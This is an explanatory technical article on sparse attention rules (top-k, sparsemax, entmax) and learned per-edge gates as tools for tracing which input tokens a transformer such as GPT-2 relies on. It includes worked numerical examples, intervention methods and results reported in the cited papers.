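# Sparse and hard attention as a way to trace which tokens a transformer used

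## How attention moves information between tokens, and what it means to trace it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the sequence. Ordinary attention mixes in information from every earlier position, giving most of them tiny weights, so it is hard to tell which words of a prompt an answer depends on. Sparse attention sets most of these weights to exactly zero, and hard attention makes each connection either on or off.

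Engineers developed sparse attention mainly to save computation on long texts. Some interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, now use it because when only a few connections remain, a person may be able to follow them from an answer back to the words it came from.

A short prompt makes the problem concrete: `The opposite of "large" is "`. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, mapped how GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes it. The string ends in an opening quotation mark, and the right continuation is *small*. GPT-2 splits it into eight tokens:

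| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | opposite | of | " | large | " | is | " |

The model makes its prediction at position 8, where the token is a quotation mark. Which position supplied "small"?

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2's smallest version. From then on it holds one vector per position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feed-forward network. Neither part overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector $x_i^{(\ell)}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it in essentially this form,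 leaving out a normalisation step that rescales each vector:

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_{k,i} + \text{MLP}_{k,i}\right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

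The MLP and normalisation process each position separately, so only attention can move information from one position to another. Without attention, GPT-2 would have to predict the word after `is "` from only the quotation mark and its position in the sequence.

This complicates tracing because a position and its token are equivalent only at the input. After the first attention layer, the vector at position 5 may carry information from "opposite" at position 2 as well as from "large". Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often reserves some of its directions for information about other tokens. Information written in those directions stays until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

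### The attention formula

Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, twelve per layer in the smallest GPT-2. A head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query belongs to the position that receives information (the reading position), while the key and the value belong to the position that provides it (the source position). The head scores each pair by a dot product,

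$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. That next step is the softmax function, which turns the scores for one reading position into positive weights that sum to one:

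$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and writes the total to the reading position through an output matrix:

$$\text{head output at } i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Both sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask lets a token read from itself and earlier tokens but not from later ones (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

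The term $a_{ij} W_O v_j$ in the last sum is everything that one head moves from position $j$ to position $i$. When the weight $a_{ij}$ is above zero, the source position, reading position and head together form an attention edge, and a trace consists of these edges. Queries and keys determine where a head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues build much of their analysis on this separation.

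Suppose one head, reading at position 8, gives "large" a score of 6 and each of the other seven positions a score of 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403$ and $e^0 = 1$, "large" gets a weight of 403/410, or about 0.983, and the other positions get about 0.0024 each.

### Why every earlier position is formally a source

Softmax can't reduce those seven weights to zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. In *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, Martins and Astudillo (2016) describe it as a limitation of softmax that its output "always has full support", where the support is the set of source positions with non-zero weight. In a dense model, meaning one with ordinary softmax attention, the support at position 8 is all eight positions, in every head and for every text. The five-word prompt has eight tokens, which form 36 visible pairs of positions, counting each position paired with itself.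 GPT-2 has 144 heads across its twelve layers, so the prompt has 5,184 attention edges. A 64-token prompt has about 300,000.

Ignoring small weights can discard most of the total weight when the prompt is long. With the invented scores above, a 1% cut-off would leave "large" as the only source, which looks reasonable. If the prompt grows to 2,000 tokens with the same scores, the weight on "large" falls to about 17% and each of the others gets 0.04%, so the same cut-off discards 83% of the total weight. The value vectors also differ in length, so a small weight on a long vector can move more than a larger weight on a short one. The analyst has to choose the cut-off, because the formula doesn't specify one.

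Training a softmax model with a penalty that favors small weights has the same problem. Draye and colleagues point out that the penalty would leave weights small but not zero, so information could still flow through them. Getting exact zeros requires a different rule, such as Top-k, sparsemax or entmax, or a learned gate that switches off individual edges.

The one exception comes from computer arithmetic, where limited precision makes a small enough exponential round to zero. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, put the threshold at an exponent of about −103 in the 32-bit format and about −92 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Models with ALiBi, a method that lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two positions, do cross it on long texts. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that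 at any fixed precision only a limited number of softmax weights can be non-zero, because the weights sum to at most one and each non-zero weight is at least as large as the smallest positive number in the format. For bfloat16 that limit is around $10^{40}$ positions, so the theorem doesn't matter for real prompts, but the ALiBi zeros do. No information moves along an edge whose weight has rounded to zero. With ALiBi, though, such a zero may reflect little more than distance and the number format, so it is poor evidence that the model had learned to do without that position.

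### Attribution by intervention

If every position is a source, listing the sources doesn't show which tokens the model used. Researchers therefore use a causal definition, in which a token mattered to an output if changing or removing it changes the output.

To apply the definition, we must choose a measure of the output, commonly the difference between two logits, and a replacement for the token being tested. For example, we can replace "large" with "hot", which gives the altered prompt `The opposite of "hot" is "`, and define $y$ as the logit of "small" minus the logit of "cold". The effect of "large" is then $y$ on the original prompt minus $y$ on the altered one.

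The result depends on the replacement. If "big" replaces "large", the best answer is still "small", so $y$ might hardly change. That wouldn't show that the model ignored position 5, because both words call for the same answer. Replacing "opposite" with "meaning" does change the right answer, so a model that gets both prompts right must have used "opposite" too. No single position supplies "small", which doesn't occur in the prompt. "Large" is the word to invert, "opposite" is the instruction to invert it, and the pairing of "large" with "small" is stored in the model's learned weights. An experiment can establish which positions raise the logit of "small" relative to that of a stated rival, and by how much.

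Swapping words tests the model without looking inside it. Barez and colleagues call methods that find influential inputs "input attribution" and note that they do not address internal mechanisms. A trace is meant to also show the route information takes through the network, which requires interventions inside it, of which there are two basic kinds.

Ablation removes a component or an edge, or replaces its value with zero or with an average over many texts. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain the case for using an average. Zero may produce internal values that never occur in normal operation, and the output then changes because the network is in an abnormal state. An analyst can remove a single edge in two ways, either by setting its weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged, or by setting its score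 to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the other weights grow until they sum to one. In the invented example, removing "large" by the second method raises each of the other seven weights from 0.0024 to 0.143, almost sixtyfold, so the measured effect combines the loss of one edge with the growth of the other seven.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from another prompt. The analyst runs the "hot" prompt, stores the internal values, then runs the "large" prompt with one stored value pasted in. If $y$ drops, the original value carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. The method cannot detect the role of anything the prompts have in common. Positions 1 to 4 come before the changed word and cannot read from it, so their vectors are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. This does not show that "opposite" plays no part.

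A null result from an ablation also needs careful interpretation. Kadem and Zheng describe a case where two components do the same job, so removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large effect.

### Direct and total effect

The total effect of an input token is the change in the output when someone alters the token and lets every layer recompute. The direct effect of an edge is much narrower. The analyst subtracts the edge's contribution $a_{ij} W_O v_j$ from the residual stream and holds every other head and MLP output at its original value, so that the change can reach the logits only by staying in the running sum. (One can also remove an edge and let the later layers recompute. That gives the edge's own total effect, and published numbers are comparable only if they use the same version.)

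Two imaginary models show how much direct and total effects can differ. In model A, a late head at position 8 reads the word "large" at position 5 and moves that information straight to the answer. The edge has a strong direct effect, and "large" has a strong total effect. In model B, an early head copies "large" from position 5 to the closing quotation mark at position 6, and a late head at position 8 reads position 6. The total effect of "large" can be exactly as strong as in model A, but the early edge has zero direct effect on the answer by definition, because it writes to position 6 and the model takes its answer from position 8. The late edge, whose source is the quotation mark, has all of the direct effect.

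A token can also affect the answer by changing where heads read, even if none of its own information reaches the answer. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to separate this influence from that of the information heads move. Their method runs the model once to record all the attention weights, then runs it again on an altered input with those weights fixed. Since the heads read from the same places in both runs, any remaining change comes from what they moved. In a simplified transformer without MLPs, fixing the weights makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, and the contributions of the separate routes add up exactly. MLPs are nonlinear, so in a real model the direct effects need not sum to the total.

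A trace that freezes the attention weights also takes for granted where the head read. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) object that for many prompts this is what needs explaining. In their example, a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question. A trace from the answer back to the token "B" in the list of options is correct, but it doesn't show why the head read from B and not from C.

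### Three claims a trace can make

An arrow from "large" to the last position could mean any of three things, and people who publish such arrows do not always say which one they mean.

1. Possibility: the position could have contributed to the output.
2. Amount: the position contributed this much.
3. Origin: the information came from this token of the original text.

A single head's support, the set of positions with nonzero attention weight, shows where the head could have moved information from. If the weight from position 5 to position 8 is exactly zero, that head moved nothing between them on this prompt, and no experiment is needed to show it. In a dense model, every visible position has nonzero weight, so the support rules none of them out.

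Measuring how much a token contributed requires an intervention. The attention weight alone is a poor measure because the head multiplies it by a value vector that may be close to zero. Elhage and colleagues observe that when nothing in the text matches, heads sometimes put their weight on a default position with a small value vector. They therefore scale each weight by the length of the value vector, which shows how large a vector the head moved. This is a better measure, but it doesn't show whether later layers ignore or cancel that vector.

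To find which input tokens the information came from, the analyst has to trace it back through the layers or alter the input tokens themselves. Suppose ablation has shown that a late edge from position 5 to position 8 accounts for most of $y$. The ablation result would be the same whether the vector at position 5 in that layer holds "large", both "large" and "opposite", or some blend that already means "the opposite of large".

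A plausible explanation makes sense to the person reading it, whereas a faithful one matches what the model used. Kadem and Zheng treat the two as independent and tie faithfulness to prediction, so removing what a faithful explanation marks as important should damage the output, and removing the rest should not. In the example prompt, anyone who knows English would draw the arrow from "large" to "small" before looking inside any model, so finding that arrow in an attention map feels like confirmation whether or not the model depends on it. Most readers would take a faithful trace of model B for a mistake, because it would show the last step coming from a closing quotation mark.

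## Top-k, sparsemax and entmax: rules that set attention weights to exactly zero

Top-k, sparsemax and entmax use the same query-key scores as softmax, but they can set weights to exactly zero. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the rest of the attention layer stays the same.

Suppose a head at some reading position can see four positions and scores them 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0. The rules give these weights:

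| Rule | Score 2.0 | Score 1.5 | Score 0.3 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.544 | 0.330 | 0.099 | 0.027 |
| Top-2 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.674 | 0.326 | 0 | 0 |

All three sparse rules drop the same two positions here, but they reach that result differently, and on other scores they disagree.

### Top-k

Top-k keeps the $k$ highest scores and discards the rest. *Explicit Sparse Transformer* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tested a version on translation in which the head replaces every score below the $k$-th highest in the row with minus infinity, then applies softmax as usual. With $k = 2$, the two remaining scores have exponentials of 7.39 and 4.48, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.622 and 0.378. Deleting the two smallest softmax weights and dividing the others by their total, 0.874, gives the same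 result.

Top-k attention requires choosing $k$ in advance. Zhao and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 and found that 8 consistently beat dense attention on two translation datasets. But a fixed $k$ can prune a trace too little or too much. A reading position that sees $k$ or fewer positions keeps all of them, so top-8 would remove none of the 5,184 edges in the eight-token prompt about the opposite of "large". On a 2,000-token prompt, the last position would keep 8 sources in every head, whether the head needed one or thirty.

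### Sparsemax and sparsegen

Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax as the list of weights that lies closest to the list of scores $z$:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\ \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For two positions, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the two scores are far apart, the closest point to the scores on the segment is one of its ends, where one weight is zero.

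To find the closest point, Martins and Astudillo subtract the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replace negative results with zero. Their algorithm finds the threshold by sorting:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,z_{(k)}$ is greater than the sum of the $k$ highest scores.
3. Set $\tau$ to that sum minus one, divided by $k$.
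4. Give each position the weight $\max(0,\ z_i - \tau)$.

In the example, the test in step 2 succeeds for $k=1$ (3.0 against 2.0) and $k=2$ (4.0 against 3.5) but fails for $k=3$ (1.9 against 3.8), so the head keeps two positions. The threshold is $(3.5 - 1)/2 = 1.25$, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Sparsemax weights, like softmax weights, depend only on the differences between scores. When the highest score exceeds the next by at least 1, sparsemax gives it all the weight, whereas softmax only approaches that result as the gap grows.

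Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, add a parameter $\lambda < 1$ that controls how sparse the weights are. The simplest version of their rule, sparsegen, minimises $\lVert p - z \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert p \rVert^2$. With a positive $\lambda$, the second term favors uneven weights. They show that this equals sparsemax on rescaled scores:

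$$\text{sparsegen}(z; \lambda) = \text{sparsemax}\left(\frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the example scores double, the lead of the first position grows to exactly 1, and the weights become (1, 0, 0, 0). With $\lambda = -3$ the scores shrink to a quarter and the weights become about (0.517, 0.392, 0.092, 0). As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the highest score takes everything, and as it goes to minus infinity the weights become equal. (One sentence in the paper states these two limits the wrong way round, but its equations are correct.)

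### Entmax

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, connect softmax and sparsemax by a single number, $\alpha$. They define α-entmax as the solution of

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\max}\ \ p \cdot z + H_\alpha(p), \qquad H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^\alpha\right)$$

The first term grows when weight goes to high scores. The second, the Tsallis entropy, grows when the weight is spread out. At $\alpha = 1$, where $H_\alpha$ becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy, the solution is softmax, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is sparsemax. Any $\alpha$ above 1 can produce exact zeros, and the solution again uses a threshold:

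$$p_i = \max\left(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i - \tau\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

For most values of $\alpha$ there is no direct formula for $\tau$, but the sum of the weights falls as $\tau$ rises, so a computer can find $\tau$ by repeatedly halving an interval. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the halved scores are 1.0, 0.75, 0.15 and −0.5, and each weight is the square of what remains after subtracting $\tau$. The search starts with $\tau$ between 0 and 0.5. At the midpoint, 0.25, the weights sum to 0.81, which is below 1, so $\tau$ must be lower. At 0.125 they sum to 1.16, which is above 1, so $\tau$ must be higher. A few more steps bring $\tau$ to about 0.179.

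For $\alpha = 1.5$, Peters and colleagues also give an exact method. They sort the halved scores and, for the top $\rho$ of them, compute the mean $M$ and the sum of squared deviations from the mean $S$. The candidate threshold is

$$\tau = M - \sqrt{\frac{1 - S}{\rho}}$$

The correct $\rho$ gives a threshold between the last score kept and the first score dropped. For $\rho = 2$ in the example, $M = 0.875$ and $S = 0.03125$, which gives $\tau = 0.179$. That lies between 0.75 and 0.15, so the method stops. The weights are $0.821^2 = 0.674$ and $0.571^2 = 0.326$.

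If the third position's score rose only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.4, 1.5-entmax would give it a weight of 0.0004, while sparsemax would give it zero until its score passed 1.25. An entmax support can therefore include positions that contribute almost nothing. With only two positions, 1.5-entmax gives all the weight to the higher-scoring one once their scores differ by 2, while sparsemax does so at a difference of 1.

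In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) learn a separate $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 for each head during training. They warn that $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine how many source tokens get nonzero weight. A model can learn larger or smaller query and key matrices, which stretches or compresses the scores and makes the weights sparser or denser at the same $\alpha$. The same reasoning applies to sparsegen's $\lambda$.

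### Choosing a rule

The training speeds in the last row come from Zhao and colleagues, who measured all three rules on the same German-to-English translation task.

| | Top-k | Sparsemax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per reading position | $k$, or all if fewer are visible | Varies with the scores | Varies with the scores |
| Gradient to an excluded score | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Weight of a position as it enters the support | Jumps up from zero | Rises in a straight line from zero | Rises along a curve from zero |
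| Can a head read nothing? | No | No | No |
| Training speed relative to softmax | 98% | 80% | 82% |

Sparsemax and entmax suit tracing better than top-k in one respect. They keep one token when a head has one clear match and several when it has several close candidates, so the number of tokens kept is informative. Under top-k, the choice of k sets that number.

The zero gradients affect what a model can learn. Training adjusts each number according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. A small change to an excluded score leaves the head's output as it was, so training gets no signal that the position might have been useful. Under softmax, even the position with a weight of 0.027 sends back a small signal. Peters and colleagues derive one formula for the whole family,

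$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = u_i\,\delta_{ij} - \frac{u_i u_j}{\sum_m u_m}, \qquad u_i = \begin{cases} p_i^{\,2-\alpha} & \text{if } p_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } p_i = 0\end{cases}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For sparsemax every $u_i$ in the support equals 1, so the gradient is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0). With 1.5-entmax it depends on the weights, and Peters and colleagues suggest that this may make it more informative.

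An excluded position can return, because the gradients of the surviving scores change the query vector and the matrices that all positions share, which also changes the excluded scores. A returning position's weight jumps under top-k but grows continuously from zero under sparsemax. Suppose the third score in the example climbs from 0.3. Under top-2, its weight stays at zero until the score passes 1.5, then jumps to 0.378 while the second position's weight falls from 0.378 to zero. Under sparsemax, its weight starts to grow when the score passes 1.25 and reaches only 0.167 when the score ties with the second at 1.5. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaSplash-2* that the jumps under top-k can make training unstable.

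All three rules force the weights to sum to one, so a head always has to put weight on at least one position. When no token matches the head's query and the scores are all about equal, sparsemax and entmax spread the weight over every position, which makes the support as wide as possible even though no token stood out. Alternatively, the head may put its weight on a default position with a small value vector, as some dense heads do, and all three rules keep that edge. Gates that switch edges off individually can leave a head with no source, provided nothing rescales the remaining weights.

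Top-k is the easiest of these rules to apply to a trained softmax model. *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* (2021) applies it to UnifiedQA, a trained question-answering model, without further training, and reports a close approximation of dense attention even for small $k$. In *EntmaxKV*, Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026) prove a bound that indicates when this should work. If no value vector is longer than $B$, then discarding positions with a total softmax weight of $\delta$ and rescaling the rest moves the head's output by at most $2B\delta$. In the four-score example, top-2 discards a weight of 0.126, so the output can move by up to about a quarter of $B$, which is a lot for a single head. The errors from many heads and layers can also add up.

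Entmax is a bigger change, because it also redistributes weight among the tokens it keeps and gives all the weight to one token if its score is far enough ahead. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) does substitute entmax without further training, but only in the final layers of a model that links images and text. The entmax language models below all used the rule during training.

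### Hard attention

In the strictest form of hard attention, a head selects exactly one position to read. With the example scores, it would take the first position's full value vector and nothing from the other three. This would simplify a trace, because an analyst wouldn't have to decide whether a weight of 0.0004 matters.

A head that always picks the highest score is hard to train because a small change to any score, such as raising the top one from 2.0 to 2.01, doesn't change which token it picks. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore zero except at exact ties, where the choice flips abruptly and no gradient exists. Top-k with $k = 1$ has the same problem because its one remaining weight is always 1. A sparsemax or entmax row that puts all its weight on one source also gets no gradient, but other rows in the same head usually have more than one source and can still train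 the shared matrices.

Peters and colleagues list two workarounds, which they say complicate training drastically. In imitation learning, someone supplies examples of correct choices. In policy-gradient methods, the head draws a source at random, using its softmax weights as probabilities, and training makes that choice more likely if the loss was low. In the example, the head would pick the first position in about 54% of runs and the fourth in about 3%. Each run gives the loss for only one combination of choices. GPT-2's 144 heads would make over a thousand choices on the eight-token prompt, so one loss value gives little information about which of them helped. Martins and Astudillo presented sparsemax as a compromise, since it can select a single source when one score is well above the rest and still has a usable gradient when the scores are closer. Learned gates are another way to make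 on-off choices.

### Where the interpretability claim comes from

The idea that sparse attention makes a model easier to interpret predates the use of sparse attention in transformers. In 2016, Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on 570,000 sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their model was a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, with a single attention step over the words of the first sentence. It scored 82.20% on the test set with sparsemax, 82.08% with softmax and 80.99% without attention.

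They called the selection "compact and more interpretable" based on four sentence pairs. In one, the first sentence describes a boy who rides a camel through a crowd while talking on his cellphone, and the second says that a boy is riding an animal. The model gave non-zero weight only to "rides on" and "camel". A person would choose the same words, but the four examples don't show whether the model relied on the words it selected.

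Peters and colleagues tested sparse attention on translation in 2019, again with recurrent networks. On German-to-English validation sentences, softmax attended to 24.25 source positions on average, 1.5-entmax to 5.55 and sparsemax to 3.75. They reported better interpretability with no loss of accuracy, and illustrated it with a map of the non-zero weights for a translated sentence. Entmax models had the best translation scores in all six language directions, but this comparison changed the output layer as well as the attention. When the team varied the two separately on German to English, sparser attention had only a very small positive effect and the output layer mattered much more. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace's influential critique of attention weights as explanations had examined only dense attention.

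Correia and colleagues used entmax in the transformer later that year, again for translation. From English to German, a model with learned $\alpha$ scored 26.93 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 26.02 for softmax. The differences on three other datasets were smaller. They used "interpretability" in a different sense from earlier work, arguing that sparsity makes it easier to see what each head specialises in. Their heads differed more from one another than softmax heads did.

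They also found that many heads stayed dense, still giving weight to every position at the end of training. Most $\alpha$ values fell during the first thousand or so training steps, and only some rose again afterwards. Attention was denser in the decoder, which writes the translation and sees only earlier words, than in the encoder, which sees the whole source sentence. Correia and colleagues concluded that entirely sparse transformers may be suboptimal, and speculated that a decoder needs to keep most of its words because it has fewer to read from. This concern applies directly to GPT-style language models, which consist only of a decoder.

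### Entmax in language models since 2025

For several years, slow computation kept entmax out of large language models. Correia and colleagues trained at 90% of softmax's speed with fixed $\alpha = 1.5$ and at 75% with learned $\alpha$, but Zhao and colleagues, using a different implementation, measured only about 27% for learned $\alpha$. FlashAttention then made softmax faster still by processing scores in blocks on a graphics chip, without ever storing the full table. It can do this because softmax divides by a sum that the chip can update block by block. The entmax threshold depends on all the scores at once, and finding it takes repeated passes over them.

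*AdaSplash* (2025) reduced the number of passes by searching for the threshold faster, and saved time by skipping blocks in which every weight is zero. Gonçalves and colleagues improved on it by first building a coarse histogram of the scores, which gives an initial guess so close to the threshold that one or two refinements are enough. Their program matches or beats FlashAttention-2 in training time per step when more than about 60% of the blocks are all-zero, which often happens on long texts.

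Exact zeros should also help most in long texts. With the invented scores for "large", lengthening the prompt to 2,000 tokens cut its softmax weight to about 17%. Under sparsemax or 1.5-entmax, its weight would stay at 100%, because the other positions stay below the threshold no matter how many there are. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that adding a token with a low enough score leaves all existing entmax weights unchanged, while under softmax it always lowers them.

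In practice, plain entmax also breaks down on long inputs. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on 64-token sequences to look up values by their keys, then tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times as long:

| Rule | 256 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0% | 97.8% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Top-32 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5-entmax | 100.0% | 92.7% | 66.8% | 9.3% |
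| ASEntmax | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues explain that the range of the scores widens as the number of positions $n$ grows, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$ for random scores. As a result, they say, a head that is suitably selective on short texts drops too many tokens on long ones. Their variant, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta(\log n)^\gamma$ before applying entmax. Each head computes its own $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the text, and a negative $\gamma$ offsets the widening.

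They then trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. They also tested Scalable Softmax, a dense rule that multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with length. On short tasks the rules performed about equally. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, softmax had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 12.71, Scalable Softmax 12.31, plain entmax 10.07 and ASEntmax 10.01. When the models had to find a planted fact in 16,000 tokens of filler, softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time, plain entmax 1.2%, Scalable Softmax 75.2% and ASEntmax 97.4%. Most of the improvement in retrieval therefore seems to come from rescaling the scores, while the zeros matter more for perplexity.

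The benefit also depends on how the model represents position. Gonçalves and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters and tested them on RULER, a set of retrieval, tracking and counting tasks on long texts. With RoPE, a widely used method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, entmax scored lower than softmax at every length (23.4 against 27.3 at 32,000 tokens). With NAPE, in which half the heads use ALiBi and the other half have no position signal, entmax scored higher at every length (39.4 against 36.8 at 32,000 tokens). The gap with NAPE was wider on tasks that require learning from examples in the prompt, where entmax averaged 62.2 and softmax 46.1.

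But NAPE makes the zeros harder to interpret. Vasylenko and colleagues show that under entmax, ALiBi's distance penalty gives every position beyond a cutoff a weight of exactly zero, so the earlier caution about ALiBi zeros applies to the half of NAPE's heads that use ALiBi.

Exact zeros can also speed up text generation in a trained model, which must normally fetch the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new token. Duarte and colleagues' method estimates which parts of the stored text could contain positions above the threshold and fetches only those. If the selection includes the whole support, the head's output is exactly the same as if everything had been loaded, whereas a softmax model always loses something when it skips a position. At one million tokens of context, the method ran up to 5.5 times as fast as full entmax attention and 2.88 times as fast as full softmax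 attention.

*Elastic Threshold Attention* (2026) introduces another adaptive rule, which learns its thresholds during training. A 1.45-billion-parameter model using this rule matches the perplexity of dense attention on three text collections. Some production models instead use a separate component to select the tokens available to attention.

These rules can still leave too many nonzero weights for a person to follow. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) includes an entmax model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, in which 43% of the attention weights are exactly zero. At that rate, the eight-token prompt would still have nearly 3,000 of its 5,184 edges, and a 64-token prompt would have about 170,000. Entmax allows a head to drop sources, but the training objective only rewards good predictions, so training doesn't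 push a head to drop a source that does no harm. Getting down to a few dozen edges requires a training objective that penalises each edge the model keeps.

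## Adding learned on-off gates to a trained model

Draye and colleagues put a gate on every attention edge of a trained dense model, then train the model further with a penalty for each gate that stays open. They first posted the method in December 2025 as *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* and later retitled the paper. In their GPT-2 run, about one edge in 450 remains while the model's average prediction error stays under a preset limit.

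### One gate for every edge

A gate is a number that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). For reading position $i$ and source position $j$, each head draws its gate at random:

$$A_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } p_{ij} = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}, \quad \text{otherwise } A_{ij} = 0$$

The gate design comes from *SPARTAN*, a model of moving objects by Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024). Each gate uses the same query and key as the head's attention weights, so the gates add no parameters and the trained weights load unchanged.

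The gate formula doesn't divide the dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$. In GPT-2 that divisor is 8, so each gate's input is eight times the attention score. The four scores from the previous section, 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0, become 16, 12, 2.4 and −8. The first two gates are then almost certain to open, the third opens with probability 0.917, and the fourth with probability 0.0003.

Now suppose training lowers all four scores by 1. The softmax weights stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. But the gate inputs become 8, 4, −5.6 and −16, which give probabilities of 0.9997, 0.982, 0.004 and practically zero. A head can therefore close gates without changing how it ranks the positions. GPT-2 can do this easily because it adds a learned constant vector to every key (omitted from the formulas above), which shifts all the scores of a reading position by the same amount.

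The head multiplies each softmax weight by its gate:

$$\text{head output at } i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j$$

With the softmax weights from the example, different gates give these results:

| Gates | Weights after gating | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.544, 0.330, 0.099, 0.027 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.544, 0.330, 0, 0 | 0.874 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0.027 | 0.027 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

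Top-2 keeps the same two positions as the second row but rescales their weights to 0.622 and 0.378. The gated head leaves the weights at 0.544 and 0.330, because its softmax still divides by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. As a result, a gated head can move very little information, or none, which top-k, sparsemax and entmax don't allow.

The gates disturb the model when training begins, because some of them close edges it relied on. Adding a constant inside the sigmoid function $\sigma$ would make them all start open. Draye and colleagues found this unnecessary, since their models recovered within a small number of steps.

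### Getting a gradient through a random choice

Like the hard choices in the previous section, a gate has no useful gradient of its own. Draye and colleagues get around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which Jang, Gu and Poole published in 2017. For a gate with two states it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $g = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$.
2. Open the gate if $q_i \cdot k_j + g$ is above zero. This happens with probability exactly $p_{ij}$.
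3. Use the resulting 0 or 1 to compute the model's output.
4. When computing gradients, pretend that the gate had the smooth value $\sigma\left((q_i \cdot k_j + g)/T\right)$, where the temperature $T$ sets how closely the smooth curve resembles a step.

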